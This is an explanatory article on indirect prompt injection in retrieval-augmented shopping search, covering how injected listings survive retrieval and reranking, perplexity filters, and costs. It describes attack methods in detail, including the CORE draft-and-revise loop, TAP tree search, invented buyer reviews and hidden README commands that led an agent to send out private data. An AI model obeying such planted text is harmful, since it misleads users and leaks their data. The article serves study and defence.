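# Prompt injections written by language models, and how far they get through retrieval and reranking

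## How a document reaches the model, and how each step is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for each query, and a language model uses them to answer it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined the knowledge in a model's parameters with a searchable body of outside text, partly because nobody had a good way to update what a trained model knows or to trace where its answers come from. Chatbots with web search, shopping assistants and tools that answer from a company's files now work the same way.

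Anyone who can write a web page, product listing or email that the system might fetch can also use it to show the model text meant to change what the model does. Security researchers call such text an indirect prompt injection. An attacker can use a stock command, compute a string of tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), or have a second language model write a passage that fits the surrounding page. Whether any of these works depends partly on the search system, which has to select the document before the model can answer from it.

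### One query, three stages

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for "waterproof hiking boots for wide feet". The shop's catalogue holds a listing for every product, with a title and some bullet points. The retriever scores every listing and returns a short list of candidates. The reranker compares those candidates more carefully and reorders them. The generator, a language model, reads the first few and writes the recommendation.

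Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, describe a document's path to the model as a narrowing sequence. The retriever orders all $N$ documents, the reranker takes the top $n$, the generator receives the top $k$ of the reranked list, and its answer names $m$ products, with $m \le k \le n \le N$. In their experiments, $n$ is 10, $k$ is 5 and $m$ is 3. A pair of boots that the retriever ranks eleventh therefore never reaches the reranker, even if the reranker would have put it first.

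Retrievers come in two main types. Lexical retrieval matches words. Its standard scoring function, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the document:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)+tf}$$

Here $tf$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The factor idf (inverse document frequency) is larger for rarer words, so "waterproof" counts for more than "for". The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and $b$ sets how much length matters. With the common values $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, and a listing of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 0.45 of the word's maximum, two contribute 0.63 and ten contribute 0.89. If the seller doubles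 the listing's length with text that contains no query word, the contribution of a single occurrence drops from 0.45 to 0.32, whatever the added text means.

Dense retrieval compares texts using a learned approximation of their meaning. An encoder network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates in a space where related texts should lie close together. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained one encoder for questions and another for passages, each with an output of 768 numbers. In their example, a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is answered by a passage that uses the word "villain". A word-matching system has trouble finding that passage, but an encoder can place the two phrases near each other. Similarly, a listing that mentions a roomy toe box could match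 a query about wide feet.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Karpukhin and colleagues used the plain dot product $u \cdot v$, which gives the same value when both vectors have length one. Their encoders process query and passage separately, which makes the search fast because the system can embed its whole collection in advance (21 million passages, in their case) and then embed only the query when a user searches. Each passage has a single vector for all its text, so if a seller edits the boots listing, the system has to compute a new vector, which may be nearer to the query than the old one or further away.

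A reranker handles few documents, so it can examine each one more closely. One common type, the cross-encoder, takes the query and a single document together as one input and outputs a relevance score for that pair. Listwise reranking uses a general language model instead. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) gave the model a batch of numbered passages and had it write out the numbers in order of relevance. The model produces no scores, so the method also works with commercial models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. A list of ten fits in one prompt. For lists that do not fit, the paper used a sliding window. With 100 candidates, the model sorted the last 20, then the window moved up ten places and the model sorted again, until the window reached the top. This let a strong passage near the bottom move up the list one batch at a time.

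A listwise reranker is a model trained to follow instructions, and it receives every candidate's text in the same prompt as its own instructions. Words planted in the boots listing can therefore affect the ranking, one stage before they reach the generator.

### What the attacker controls

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could affect other people's sessions, without direct access to them, by placing prompts in material that an application was likely to retrieve. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. OWASP, a software-security foundation, includes prompt injection in its list of risks in language-model applications. Its entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, separates direct injection, which comes through the user's own input, from indirect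 injection, which comes through outside sources such as websites and files.

Prompt injection works because the application's instructions and the retrieved documents reach the model as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between the two. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They list possible aims of an attack, including data theft, fraud and disinformation.

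In product search, the aim is usually commercial. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of changing content so that language-model search recommends or cites it more often. Some GEO is legitimate rewriting, but Yin and colleagues study attacks in which someone plants an injection in a product listing to raise that product in the recommendations. Sellers can do this without breaking into anything because they write their own listings.

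The attacker usually controls only the text of one document. With a shopping assistant, for example, the shopper chooses the query, the operator writes the assistant's instructions, and other sellers write the competing listings. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, limit their attacker to adding one item to the collection. This attacker cannot read the other documents or any model's parameters, and can only send text to the embedding model through its public interface and see the vectors it returns.

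Chang and colleagues insert a new document into the collection, while Yin and colleagues edit one that is already there and already ranks for the query. This difference affects how to read every retrieval figure. Yin and colleagues add an adversarial edit $\delta$ to a target document $d^*$ and replace the original with the result.

If the retriever passes on ten documents, an edited listing has to score higher than the tenth-best of the others. Its ordinary content already scored that high before the edit, so it is still retrieved unless the edit lowers its score too far. A new document has to clear a similar threshold without having ranked before, and the attacker cannot see the threshold. Chang and colleagues therefore split their item into a trigger fragment, whose only purpose is to get the item retrieved, and an attack fragment, which carries the instructions. According to *SearchInject*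 (2026), PoisonedRAG, another attack that inserts content, optimises its text both to be retrieved and to produce a chosen answer. A survival rate from an editing study measures how often a document keeps a place it already had, not how often a newly planted page would be retrieved.

### Three ways to produce the text

Yin and colleagues sort injections into three families by how much access to the target system the attacker needs.

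An instruction override is a fixed command that tells the model to drop its task and follow the planted text. The attacker needs no access to any model and can append the same wording to every document, whatever its topic. The study includes one such attack, abbreviated IOA.

To produce a language-model-written injection, the attacker has an auxiliary language model draft the text, observes the target system's output, and has the auxiliary model revise the draft, often several times. Yin and colleagues call this family "LLM-driven". It needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees the system's output but not its internals. The study includes three such attacks. CORE-review and CORE-reason are versions of one method and give the auxiliary model an example in the form of a review or a piece of reasoning. TAP explores a branching tree of alternative drafts.

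Gradient-based attacks use numerical optimisation to produce an injection. An attacker with full access to a model's weights computes which token changes would make the desired answer more probable, applies them, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The study's three gradient-based attacks, RAF, SRP and STS, each use a string of about 30 tokens.

The families are defined by how an attacker makes the text, which is only loosely related to how the text reads. A language model can also write a blunt command. Some gradient methods, such as RAF and SRP, also optimise for fluency, which should lower the string's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

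### Frozen-context and end-to-end tests

Earlier studies of GEO injections used what Yin and colleagues call a frozen-context test. The researchers fix a candidate list that already contains the target, replace the target with its attacked version, and check what the generator recommends. They do not rerun the retriever, so the edit cannot make the document lose its place in the list.

Chang and colleagues object to similar shortcuts across research on indirect injection. In some tests, the malicious text is in the "latest email" and the user asks for that email. Other tests use a corpus built around a single malicious text, or require special trigger tokens in the user's query. These tests measure what a model does after the text is retrieved, but not whether an ordinary query would retrieve it.

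An end-to-end test puts the attacked document back into the collection, re-indexes it and runs every stage from the beginning. For the boots listing, re-indexing means computing new word counts for BM25 or a new embedding for the dense retriever. The listing must then rank in the retriever's top ten to reach the reranker, and in the reranker's top five to reach the generator.

In the main tables of the study by Yin and colleagues, the frozen list passes through the reranker before reaching the generator, whereas earlier studies sent it straight to the generator. The gap between the frozen and end-to-end figures therefore reflects what happens when retrieval runs again, and excludes the reranker's effect on a frozen list. The pseudocode shows this order, putting the attacked document into its slot in the retrieved list and then reranking. The written description instead says that the frozen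 test replaces the target among the five documents that the generator normally receives, but this cannot apply to targets in sixth and tenth place.

Yin and colleagues follow an attacked document through the pipeline with three yes-or-no indicators and report the share of cases in which each is true.

| Indicator | Condition | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval survival | The attacked document is in the retriever's top 10, so the reranker receives it | $S_r@10$ |
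| Reranking exposure | The attacked document is in the reranker's top 5, so the generator receives it | $E_\rho@5$ |
| Generation success | The target product's title appears among the generator's three recommendations | $S_g@3$ |

Each later success requires the earlier ones:

$$S_g = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; E_\rho = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; S_r = 1$$

All three percentages are shares of the full set of attacked documents. In a made-up example with 100 attacked listings, the retriever returns 80, the reranker puts 40 of those in its top five, and the generator recommends 30, so the indicators are 80, 40 and 30 percent. Among the 40 listings that reached the generator, the success rate is 75 percent. A frozen-context test, which hands every listing straight to the generator, could report a figure closer to 75 percent. The figures may differ because the 40 listings that got through are not a random sample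 of the 100. Frozen-context tests overstate success mainly because they leave out the losses at retrieval and reranking.

Generation success in this sense is also a little easier to achieve than what many of the attacks aim for. Yin and colleagues define the attacker's desired output as an answer that lists the target first, but their indicator counts a success if the target's title appears anywhere in the top three. They also report the attacked document's average rank after reranking, which shows changes in rank that the yes-or-no indicators miss.

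Other papers define success differently. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses standard injection payloads as appended text and measures only whether the document gets through retrieval. *SearchInject* records whether a crafted page reaches the model's context, and counts a confirmed hijack only if the model also visibly carries out the injected task. Any of these measures can be called "attack success rate", so a rate means little without the definition of success and the number of attempts.

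### How the main comparison is set up

Yin and colleagues built their test on Amazon's ESCI data, a public collection of shopping queries and products. Human annotators labelled each product as an exact match for its query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The team used the US part of the data and kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products, because they considered shorter lists unlike real shop search. They represented each product by its title and bullet points, and left out the longer descriptions because nearly half of the products have none.

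They drew 200 of these queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5, with 55 queries in both sets. Exact matches make up 44 percent of the original labels and complements only about 5 percent, so they chose queries for which the product in tenth place carried each of the four labels 50 times in each set, then balanced sixth place as closely as they could. An irrelevant product is therefore a target about as often as an exact match. This makes labels easier to compare, but the overall averages describe a more mixed set of products than a typical search would produce.

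Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, is both the reranker and the generator. It ranks ten retrieved products with the listwise method, passes on the first five and recommends three. One appendix describes reranking the retriever's top 40 and keeping ten, but the main text, the pseudocode and the survival indicator all use ten. The model runs at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output.

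The targets are the products that the reranker ranked sixth and tenth before any attack. The generator receives only the top five of the ten products on the list, so reranking exposure starts at zero. An attack can affect the answer only by moving its target into the top five. With 200 queries, two positions and two retrievers, each of the seven attacks has 800 targets, for a total of 5,600 attacked documents.

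Computing time limited the sample size, because the gradient-based attacks took between 18 and 40 minutes per query on an H100 graphics processor. For one of them, STS, Yin and colleagues also halved the published number of optimisation steps to 1,000, after a trial on 50 queries in which longer runs mostly brought no improvement. The set-up otherwise favours gradient-based attacks, because the team optimised those that need a model's weights against the same Qwen3-8B that does the ranking and answering. A real attacker would rarely have the target's weights. However, the optimisation targets the generator's answer and does not account for the retriever.

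The success rates may not apply to models other than Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues chose it because it is an effective reranker and because their earlier work had found it highly vulnerable to injection, so a more resistant model might well give lower rates. Comparisons between the seven attacks are more reliable because all of them face the same queries, positions and pipeline, though the order of the attacks could also change with another model. Real online shops can also rank products by ratings, reviews and sales history, which a seller cannot easily forge. The team accepts that its success rates may be too high for systems that use such signals.

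## What it means for an injection to read naturally

Researchers mean different things when they call an injection natural. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the CORE attacks, measures how easily a language model predicts the words. In *TopicAttack* (2025), an injection is natural if it does not change the subject abruptly. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people reading a document notice anything wrong with it. Text written by a language model often has all three qualities, but an attacker can achieve one without the others.

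### Five properties

"Natural" can describe at least five properties of an injection. The text is fluent if its words follow one another as they would in ordinary writing. It fits the topic if it is about the same thing as the surrounding document. It is free of command-like wording if it does not tell the model what to do. It overlaps with the query if it shares words or meaning with the user's question. This overlap depends on the search as well as the text, since a sentence about roomy toe boxes overlaps with a search for wide boots but not with one for red laces. The text passes unnoticed if a person reading the document sees nothing wrong, which depends on who is reading, what they are reading for, and whether the page displays the text.

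The table describes five texts that someone could plant in the listing for hiking boots. The shopper's query was "waterproof hiking boots for wide feet". The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Planted text | Fluent | On topic | Free of commands | Overlaps query | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grammatical order to the assistant to praise a coffee chain | Yes | No | No | No | Unlikely |
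| The same order, in text that the page does not display | Yes | No | No | No | Likely |
| The words of the query, repeated without grammar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| A polite request that the assistant put these boots first | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Perhaps |
| An invented buyer's account of wearing the boots on wide feet in the rain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |

The coffee order is grammatical, so it would pass a fluency test even though it has nothing to do with boots. The repeated query is on topic and could help the listing rank, but nobody would take it for product copy.

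Hidden commands also occur outside experiments. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one group of 374 texts aimed at AI agents, which the study counts separately from attacks, about 11 percent were briefings hidden from human readers. One of these had a heading that described it as invisible to human reviewers. A plain command can therefore escape human notice even if it isn't written to read naturally.

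Overlap with the query can make a text less natural. The released code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every passage it inserts, and ordinary documents rarely begin that way. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted the question from the released PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93 percent of them, but RAGuard, a filter that checks retrieved text, missed 76 percent, up from 19 percent. Most of the passages it had caught were recognisable only because of the repeated question.

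### What perplexity measures

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. To compute it, a language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

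Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead, the product would fall to 0.0000625 and the perplexity would rise to about 11.2, roughly four times as high. The same token matters much less in a longer text. Adding it to 99 tokens with a perplexity of 2.8 raises the perplexity only to 3.0.

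Broken grammar, random characters and words that do not belong together raise perplexity. It does not measure whether a claim is true, whether a sentence is a command, or whether the text is relevant to the user's query. A change of topic raises it only briefly. The first words of the coffee order are unexpected after a paragraph about boots, but the rest is about as predictable as any other sentence about coffee. A clean listing full of model numbers and size codes could easily have a higher perplexity than a well-written attack. Scores also depend on which model does the predicting, so a perplexity of 30 in one study may not mean the same as 30 in another.

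Jin and colleagues measured the perplexity of their texts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and asked 20 annotators to rate samples for fluency and judge whether each had been manipulated. They compared unaltered listings with three kinds of added text. The "string" version is a sequence of tokens the team optimised using the gradients of a stand-in model, while a language model wrote the "reasoning" and "review" versions. The perplexity ranges below cover the four commercial models the team attacked.

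| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Fluency (1 to 5) | Judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered listing | 30–31 | 4.7 | 12.0% |
| String | 1,488–1,572 | 1.2 | 98.5% |
| Reasoning | 68–75 | 3.7 | 62.1% |
| Review | 31–33 | 4.6 | 18.4% |

GPT-2 predicts the reviews almost as well as ordinary listings, and annotators suspected them only slightly more often than unaltered listings. The reasoning texts had more than twice the perplexity of ordinary listings, and annotators suspected them in most of their judgements. These results hardly support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of text remain natural to readers. The test was small, with a handful of samples per person. Still, a language model wrote both kinds, so using one to write an injection does not by itself make the injection hard to spot.

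The team then tried a filter that removes any item with a perplexity above 50, a cut-off they chose from these same measurements. In frozen-context tests in the home and kitchen category, the filter reduced the string attack's success rate to zero. Reasoning texts had put their product first in 77 to 82 percent of trials, depending on the model, and the filter reduced this to about 3 percent. The success rate for reviews fell only from 78.5–83.5 percent to 72–78 percent.

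How well such a filter works against strings depends on how much text it scores at once. For example, a 20-token string might have a perplexity of 1,500 inside a listing whose other 280 tokens have a perplexity of 30. If the string does not change the predictions for the rest, the whole listing has a perplexity of about 39, which is below the cut-off. The filter would catch the string only by scoring it separately or in a much shorter listing. Kumar and Sahaym saw this kind of dilution in practice when a GPT-2 perplexity threshold that had caught planted medical passages largely failed after they padded the passages with ordinary clean prose.

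### How well perplexity separates planted text from clean text

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026) claims that the passages planted in earlier attacks often differ so sharply from benign text that a trivial perplexity filter can detect them with an AUC of at least 0.9.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of planted passages that a filter catches against the share of benign passages that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen benign one. A filter that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. At 0.9, the planted passage has the higher perplexity in nine out of ten such pairs.

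The DirtyRAG claim is true of some planted passages but not of others. On the passages that the PoisonedRAG team released for a set of general-knowledge questions, Kumar and Sahaym measured an AUC of 0.77 for GPT-2 perplexity, or 0.73 without the question at the front. When they used the same attack's template to generate new passages for a medical collection, the AUC was 0.993. They attribute the difference to the collections and to the models that generated the text. DirtyRAG used the claim to introduce a new attack that its designers say avoids this weakness, so they had a reason to stress the weakness.

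A perplexity filter can have a fairly good AUC and still catch nothing. Kumar and Sahaym set their threshold so that only about 1 percent of clean documents should exceed it, because a system that discards more good documents than that would soon become a nuisance. At that setting, the filter missed all of the released PoisonedRAG passages. They tended to have higher perplexity than clean documents, but none scored as high as the top 1 percent of clean ones.

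### Abruptness and commands

*TopicAttack* proposes that many injections fail because they are abrupt. When an instruction is unrelated to the surrounding document, the model tends to continue with the user's task instead. In tests on three small models, injections with a smoother change of topic beat five simpler attacks in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and defence. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in 19 of those combinations, but one model defended with SecAlign followed fewer than 1 percent of them. The tests gave the models the injected document directly, so they did not measure whether it would be retrieved.

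A smoother lead-in helps an order fit its surroundings, but the order is still there. In some documents, an order fits without any lead-in. Kao and colleagues studied README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. These guides consist largely of commands, so one more does not stand out. The team planted instructions to send private data to an outside server, then had an AI agent built on the now-superseded Claude 3.7 Sonnet work through the files. The agent read the files directly, without a retriever.

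Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that direct commands worked best, with a success rate of about 84 percent. The agent refused suggestions more often, and its logs showed that it tended to treat them as optional and skip them. Softer wording can therefore weaken an attack in a document where readers expect commands. A command is much more conspicuous in a product listing, which normally has no reason to address an assistant.

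### What human readers notice

Kao and colleagues also showed the altered README files to people. Fifteen participants reviewed three documents each, and none of them identified the planted instruction. In 53 percent of the 45 reviews, they commented on nothing abnormal. In about 7 percent, they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate but did not point to the injection. In the other 40 percent, they complained only about grammar or odd phrasing, so an injection can read awkwardly and still go unnoticed.

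Fifteen people are too few to show that readers in general would miss such text. If 18 percent of similar readers could spot it, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 15 would. All the participants were between 23 and 30 and came from one European university, though all had used README files before. Three annotators had also checked the planted instructions for plausibility, judging whether each one suited its document.

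What participants notice also depends on the task. Kao and colleagues wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading, so they asked participants to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal, and did not mention security. People looking for an attack might find more, but Kao and colleagues leave that test for later work. Such readers might also raise more false alarms. In the CORE study, Jin and colleagues asked annotators directly about manipulation, and the annotators suspected 12 percent of the unaltered listings.

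A programmer may look over a README before running an agent on it, but someone using a shopping assistant usually sees only the assistant's answer. For shopping assistants, whether people notice the planted text therefore mainly affects how long it stays online before a moderator or competitor reports it.

### Is a persuasive review a prompt injection?

The CORE reviews are the most natural of these texts by most of the five measures, and they don't need to contain any instruction to the model. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an invented buyer describes six months of testing an air fryer, criticizes rival brands by name and declares it the best. The few imperatives in the review are buying tips for the shopper. If a seller adds a similar review to the boots listing and the assistant then recommends the boots, researchers could reasonably call this prompt injection, misinformation or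 advertising.

The argument for calling such text prompt injection is that someone planted it to change a model's output. Yin and colleagues accordingly count the CORE texts, which they describe as persuasive rewrites, among prompt-injection attacks. The attacker also tunes the review to a model instead of to shoppers. When Jin and colleagues took reviews tuned on GPT-4o and tested them on three other models, the product came first in 58 to 68 percent of trials, compared with 78.5 to 83.5 percent for reviews tuned on each of those models. Models may weigh the same evidence differently, but a drop this large suggests that part of the effect comes from exploiting one model's tendencies rather than from useful information about the product.

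Other researchers reserve the term for text that carries an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as an adversarial instruction that enters through retrieval. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks, separates instructions from misleading evidence, which it calls corpus poisoning. By this definition, the invented review is misinformation. The assistant compares products on the available evidence, as asked, but some of that evidence is false. A shopper who read the same review could make the same mistake. Jin and colleagues themselves contrast their method with "direct instruction injection".

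The choice of label affects which defence looks sensible. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text does little against text that contains no instructions, whereas checking that a reviewer bought the product would help. Filters that look for signs that text was planted do not determine whether its claims are true. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly exclude fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources from their tests.

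The case for calling the added text advertising is strongest when its claims are true. Sellers write listings to sell, and a shopping assistant handles sales copy all the time. If the text accurately describes the boots and does not pretend to come from a customer, it is hard to say what the seller has done wrong. Jin and colleagues also point out that assistants largely follow the order of the search results, which hurts small businesses far down the list, and that methods like theirs could make those businesses' products more visible. They acknowledge that the same methods allow manipulation.

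That defence does not cover an invented buyer. Some researchers also treat promotion itself as a possible harm. *SafeRAG* (2025), a security benchmark, tests attacks in which disguised authoritative statements lead a system to spread "soft ads" in its answers, and *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) lists brand promotion as one aim of a poisoning attack.

An invented review can be both misinformation, because of what it claims, and an injection, because of why someone planted it. Yin and colleagues' broad definition is practical for following documents through a pipeline, since a retriever scores a false review and a direct command the same way. However, it makes attack families harder to compare. Two of their three language-model-written attacks are CORE texts, which mostly persuade, while the instruction override gives a command. A stock override is usually grammatical too, so if the CORE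 texts survive retrieval better, the reason is more likely to be their topic, wording or overlap with the query than their fluency.

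## How language models write the injected text

An attacker who wants to plant a passage in the boots listing can have a language model write it. The simplest method is to ask once and use the output. The attacker can also try each draft on the target system and have the model revise it, or train a model specifically to write injections. An attacker who learns more about the target can tailor the text to it more closely.

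| Method | What the attacker needs from the target | How the text improves |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | Nothing | It doesn't, unless the attacker asks again |
| Draft and revise (CORE) | Its rankings | A model revises one draft after each ranking |
| Tree search (TAP) | Its answers | A model rewrites several drafts and the search drops the weak ones |
| Trained attacker | Whether each attempt worked | Training makes successful kinds of text more likely |
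| Gradient optimisation, for comparison | Its weights, or those of a similar model | A program swaps tokens to raise the probability of the desired answer |

### Writing from a single request

PoisonedRAG (2024) is the best-known early example, and Kumar and Sahaym tested its released passages. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, asks a language model for a short passage that supports the answer, and adds the question at the front to help with retrieval. None of this requires information about the target system.

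Writing the injected text without feedback from the target works best when the answer is a fact that a passage can state. If someone asks who makes a certain boot, one confident sentence naming the wrong company may be enough. Getting a product ranked first is harder, because its position depends on the competing listings and on what the target model tends to rank highly. A writer who can't see either could describe the boots very well and still leave them in tenth place. Attacks on rankings therefore usually add feedback from the target.

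### Drafting and revising with CORE

CORE, the method of Jin and colleagues, uses a language model in two roles, as a generator and as an optimiser. The attacker starts with a shopper's query, the list of candidate products and the ranking the attacker would like to see. For the boots, that is a list with the boots at the top. The generator writes an argument for why a shopper might reasonably prefer this ranking, and that argument becomes the first draft. A loop then begins:

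1. The attacker appends the draft to the boots listing and gives all the candidates to the target model, which returns a ranking.
2. The optimiser scores how similar that ranking is to the desired one.
3. If the score is below 0.7, the optimiser revises the draft and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the score is high enough or the attempts run out.

The only thing the attacker learns from the target is the order of the products.

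With reviews for home and kitchen products, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the share of targets that GPT-4o ranked first from 79 to 62 percent, while raising it to 0.9 had no effect. The lower threshold may end the revisions too early. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues instead describe the threshold as a limit on how far the text may drift from the original item, which doesn't match their account of the loop.

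CORE has two styles of natural-language text. The reasoning style compares the products step by step and concludes that the target is the best match. Jin and colleagues based this style on evidence that a model's written-out reasoning strongly affects its decisions, so an argument in the same form might influence the model more. The review style presents the argument in the past tense, as the experience of someone who bought the product and compared it with others. They cite Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) for the past tense, a paper on whether models trained to refuse harmful requests still refuse them when they are phrased in the past tense.

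Although CORE treats the target as a black box, the attacker needs some access to it. To run the loop, the attacker has to see the competing listings, guess a likely query and try out an edited listing several times. On a live shopping site, a seller would have to publish every draft and wait for the site to index it. Jin and colleagues avoided this by sending the product lists directly to the models through their APIs. A seller could test drafts the same way, but only after finding out which model the shop uses, and would still have to guess what instructions the shop gives it.

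### What CORE achieved in its own tests

Jin and colleagues collected 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories and searched for each one, producing 3,000 lists of ten results. They always tried to promote the last product on each list. The targets were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. Without added text, the last product had a success rate of zero. With the best strategy, CORE moved that product to first place in 80.3 percent of trials on average, into the top three in 86.6 percent and into the top five in 91.4 percent.

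The candidate list stayed fixed throughout, so these are frozen-context results.

The baseline of zero doesn't mean that the last products were bad. The models largely kept to the order in which they received the list. Jin and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the probability that the product in position $k$ ends up first:

$$\log P(\text{first}) = f(\text{text}, \text{query}) - \lambda k + c$$

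Here $f$ measures how well the text suits the query, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each step down the list and $c$ is a constant. With the illustrative value $\lambda = 0.3$, a text in position one is about 15 times as likely to come first as the same text in position ten, because $e^{0.3 \times 9} \approx 15$. An attacker at the bottom of the list has to raise $f$ enough to cancel that penalty. The formula is an assumption and the value of $\lambda$ was not measured, but the formula shows why a product's chance of coming first can rise from none to very good without the product becoming any more relevant.

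Which style works better is less clear than the paper suggests. Jin and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 4 respond more to reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 to reviews. Their home and kitchen results fit this, but in groceries, reviews put the product first more often than reasoning did on both GPT-4o (84 against 81 percent) and Claude 4 (88 against 83.5 percent). A seller would probably do best to try both.

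The method also works outside shopping. On 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and text passages, the two styles moved the last of ten passages to first place in 74.5 to 81 percent of trials, depending on the model and style. For travel itineraries, the range was 68.5 to 76 percent. Both tests again used fixed lists.

### Searching through many drafts

CORE works on one draft at a time, so if the first argument is poor, the optimiser can only keep improving it. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer et al., 2024) used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which works on several drafts at once.

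*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, describes the general method. An attacker model writes several variations of each draft, which form the branches of a tree. A second model, the judge, scores how close each attempt came to the goal. The search drops the low-scoring branches and continues from the rest. When Yin and colleagues tested TAP on product rankings, they had the attacker model write three variations of each draft, kept up to five drafts per round and let the tree grow five levels deep. Five drafts therefore produce 15 new candidates in one round, while the same team gave CORE at most five revisions in total.

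The tree search also allows any style. CORE's attacker decides beforehand to write a review or an argument, whereas the model in a TAP search can try anything that raises the score, including a plain instruction. But pruning may discard a draft that would have worked after another revision. Genetic search, which He and colleagues also tested, avoids this by keeping a grid of candidates and changing them over many generations. Their version ran for 31 generations of eight candidates, or 248 attempts for each task.

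Jin and colleagues report that CORE easily beats TAP. On home and kitchen products, TAP reached first place in 29.5 to 34.5 percent of trials, and CORE's two natural-language styles did so in 77 to 83.5 percent. The comparison was uneven, though, because they tuned CORE's texts directly on each commercial model but wrote the TAP texts with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and then transferred them. CORE texts transferred from GPT-4o also lose some of their effect. They still do much better than TAP, but GPT-4o is a much stronger writer than Llama-3.1-8B.

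Yin and colleagues removed this difference by running both methods on Qwen3-8B. TAP did about as well as CORE with a frozen candidate list, and fell behind only when the documents had to pass through retrieval first. CORE's large lead in the original comparison may therefore come mostly from the models used.

### What the text costs to produce

Feedback-driven writing is cheap. In a sample of 1,000 products, Jin and colleagues found that CORE's reasoning style needed an average of 3.1 to 4.6 rounds per product, depending on the model. Treating each product took about 4,000 to 8,800 tokens and cost one to six US cents. At those prices, a seller could treat 500 listings for less than 30 dollars, although each text would be tuned to only one query.

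Yin and colleagues measured computing time on a single H100 graphics processor. TAP and CORE took about four hours for 200 queries, or 1.2 minutes per query. The gradient-based attacks took 18 minutes per query for STS, 28 for SRP and 40 for RAF, which is 15 to 33 times as long. Running all three gradient-based attacks on the study's 800 targets would take about 48 days on one H100.

The exact ratio is uncertain for two reasons. Yin and colleagues do not say whether the four hours cover each language-model method or all of them together; if all together, the difference is larger. They also ran TAP and CORE on vLLM, software designed to serve many requests quickly, but ran the gradient-based attacks on a standard library, so some of the gap is due to software. Still, CORE needs only a handful of model calls per text, far fewer than the number of steps in a gradient-based attack.

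An attacker using CORE or TAP can also pay for a commercial model by the token, whereas one using a gradient-based method needs hardware that can run the model used to develop the attack.

### Visibility for small sellers, or manipulation

Low cost is an argument both for and against the practice. Jin and colleagues present CORE partly as a way to make small businesses and independent creators more visible. Yin and colleagues classify the same method as "black-hat adversarial manipulation", as opposed to "white-hat" rewriting.

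Jin and colleagues found a real visibility problem in their data, but their tests don't show that CORE would help small sellers in particular. They selected targets by position rather than business size, and the last result in an Amazon search can easily belong to a big brand. A large company can also pay six cents per listing, and has more staff to repeat the process whenever the shop changes its model.

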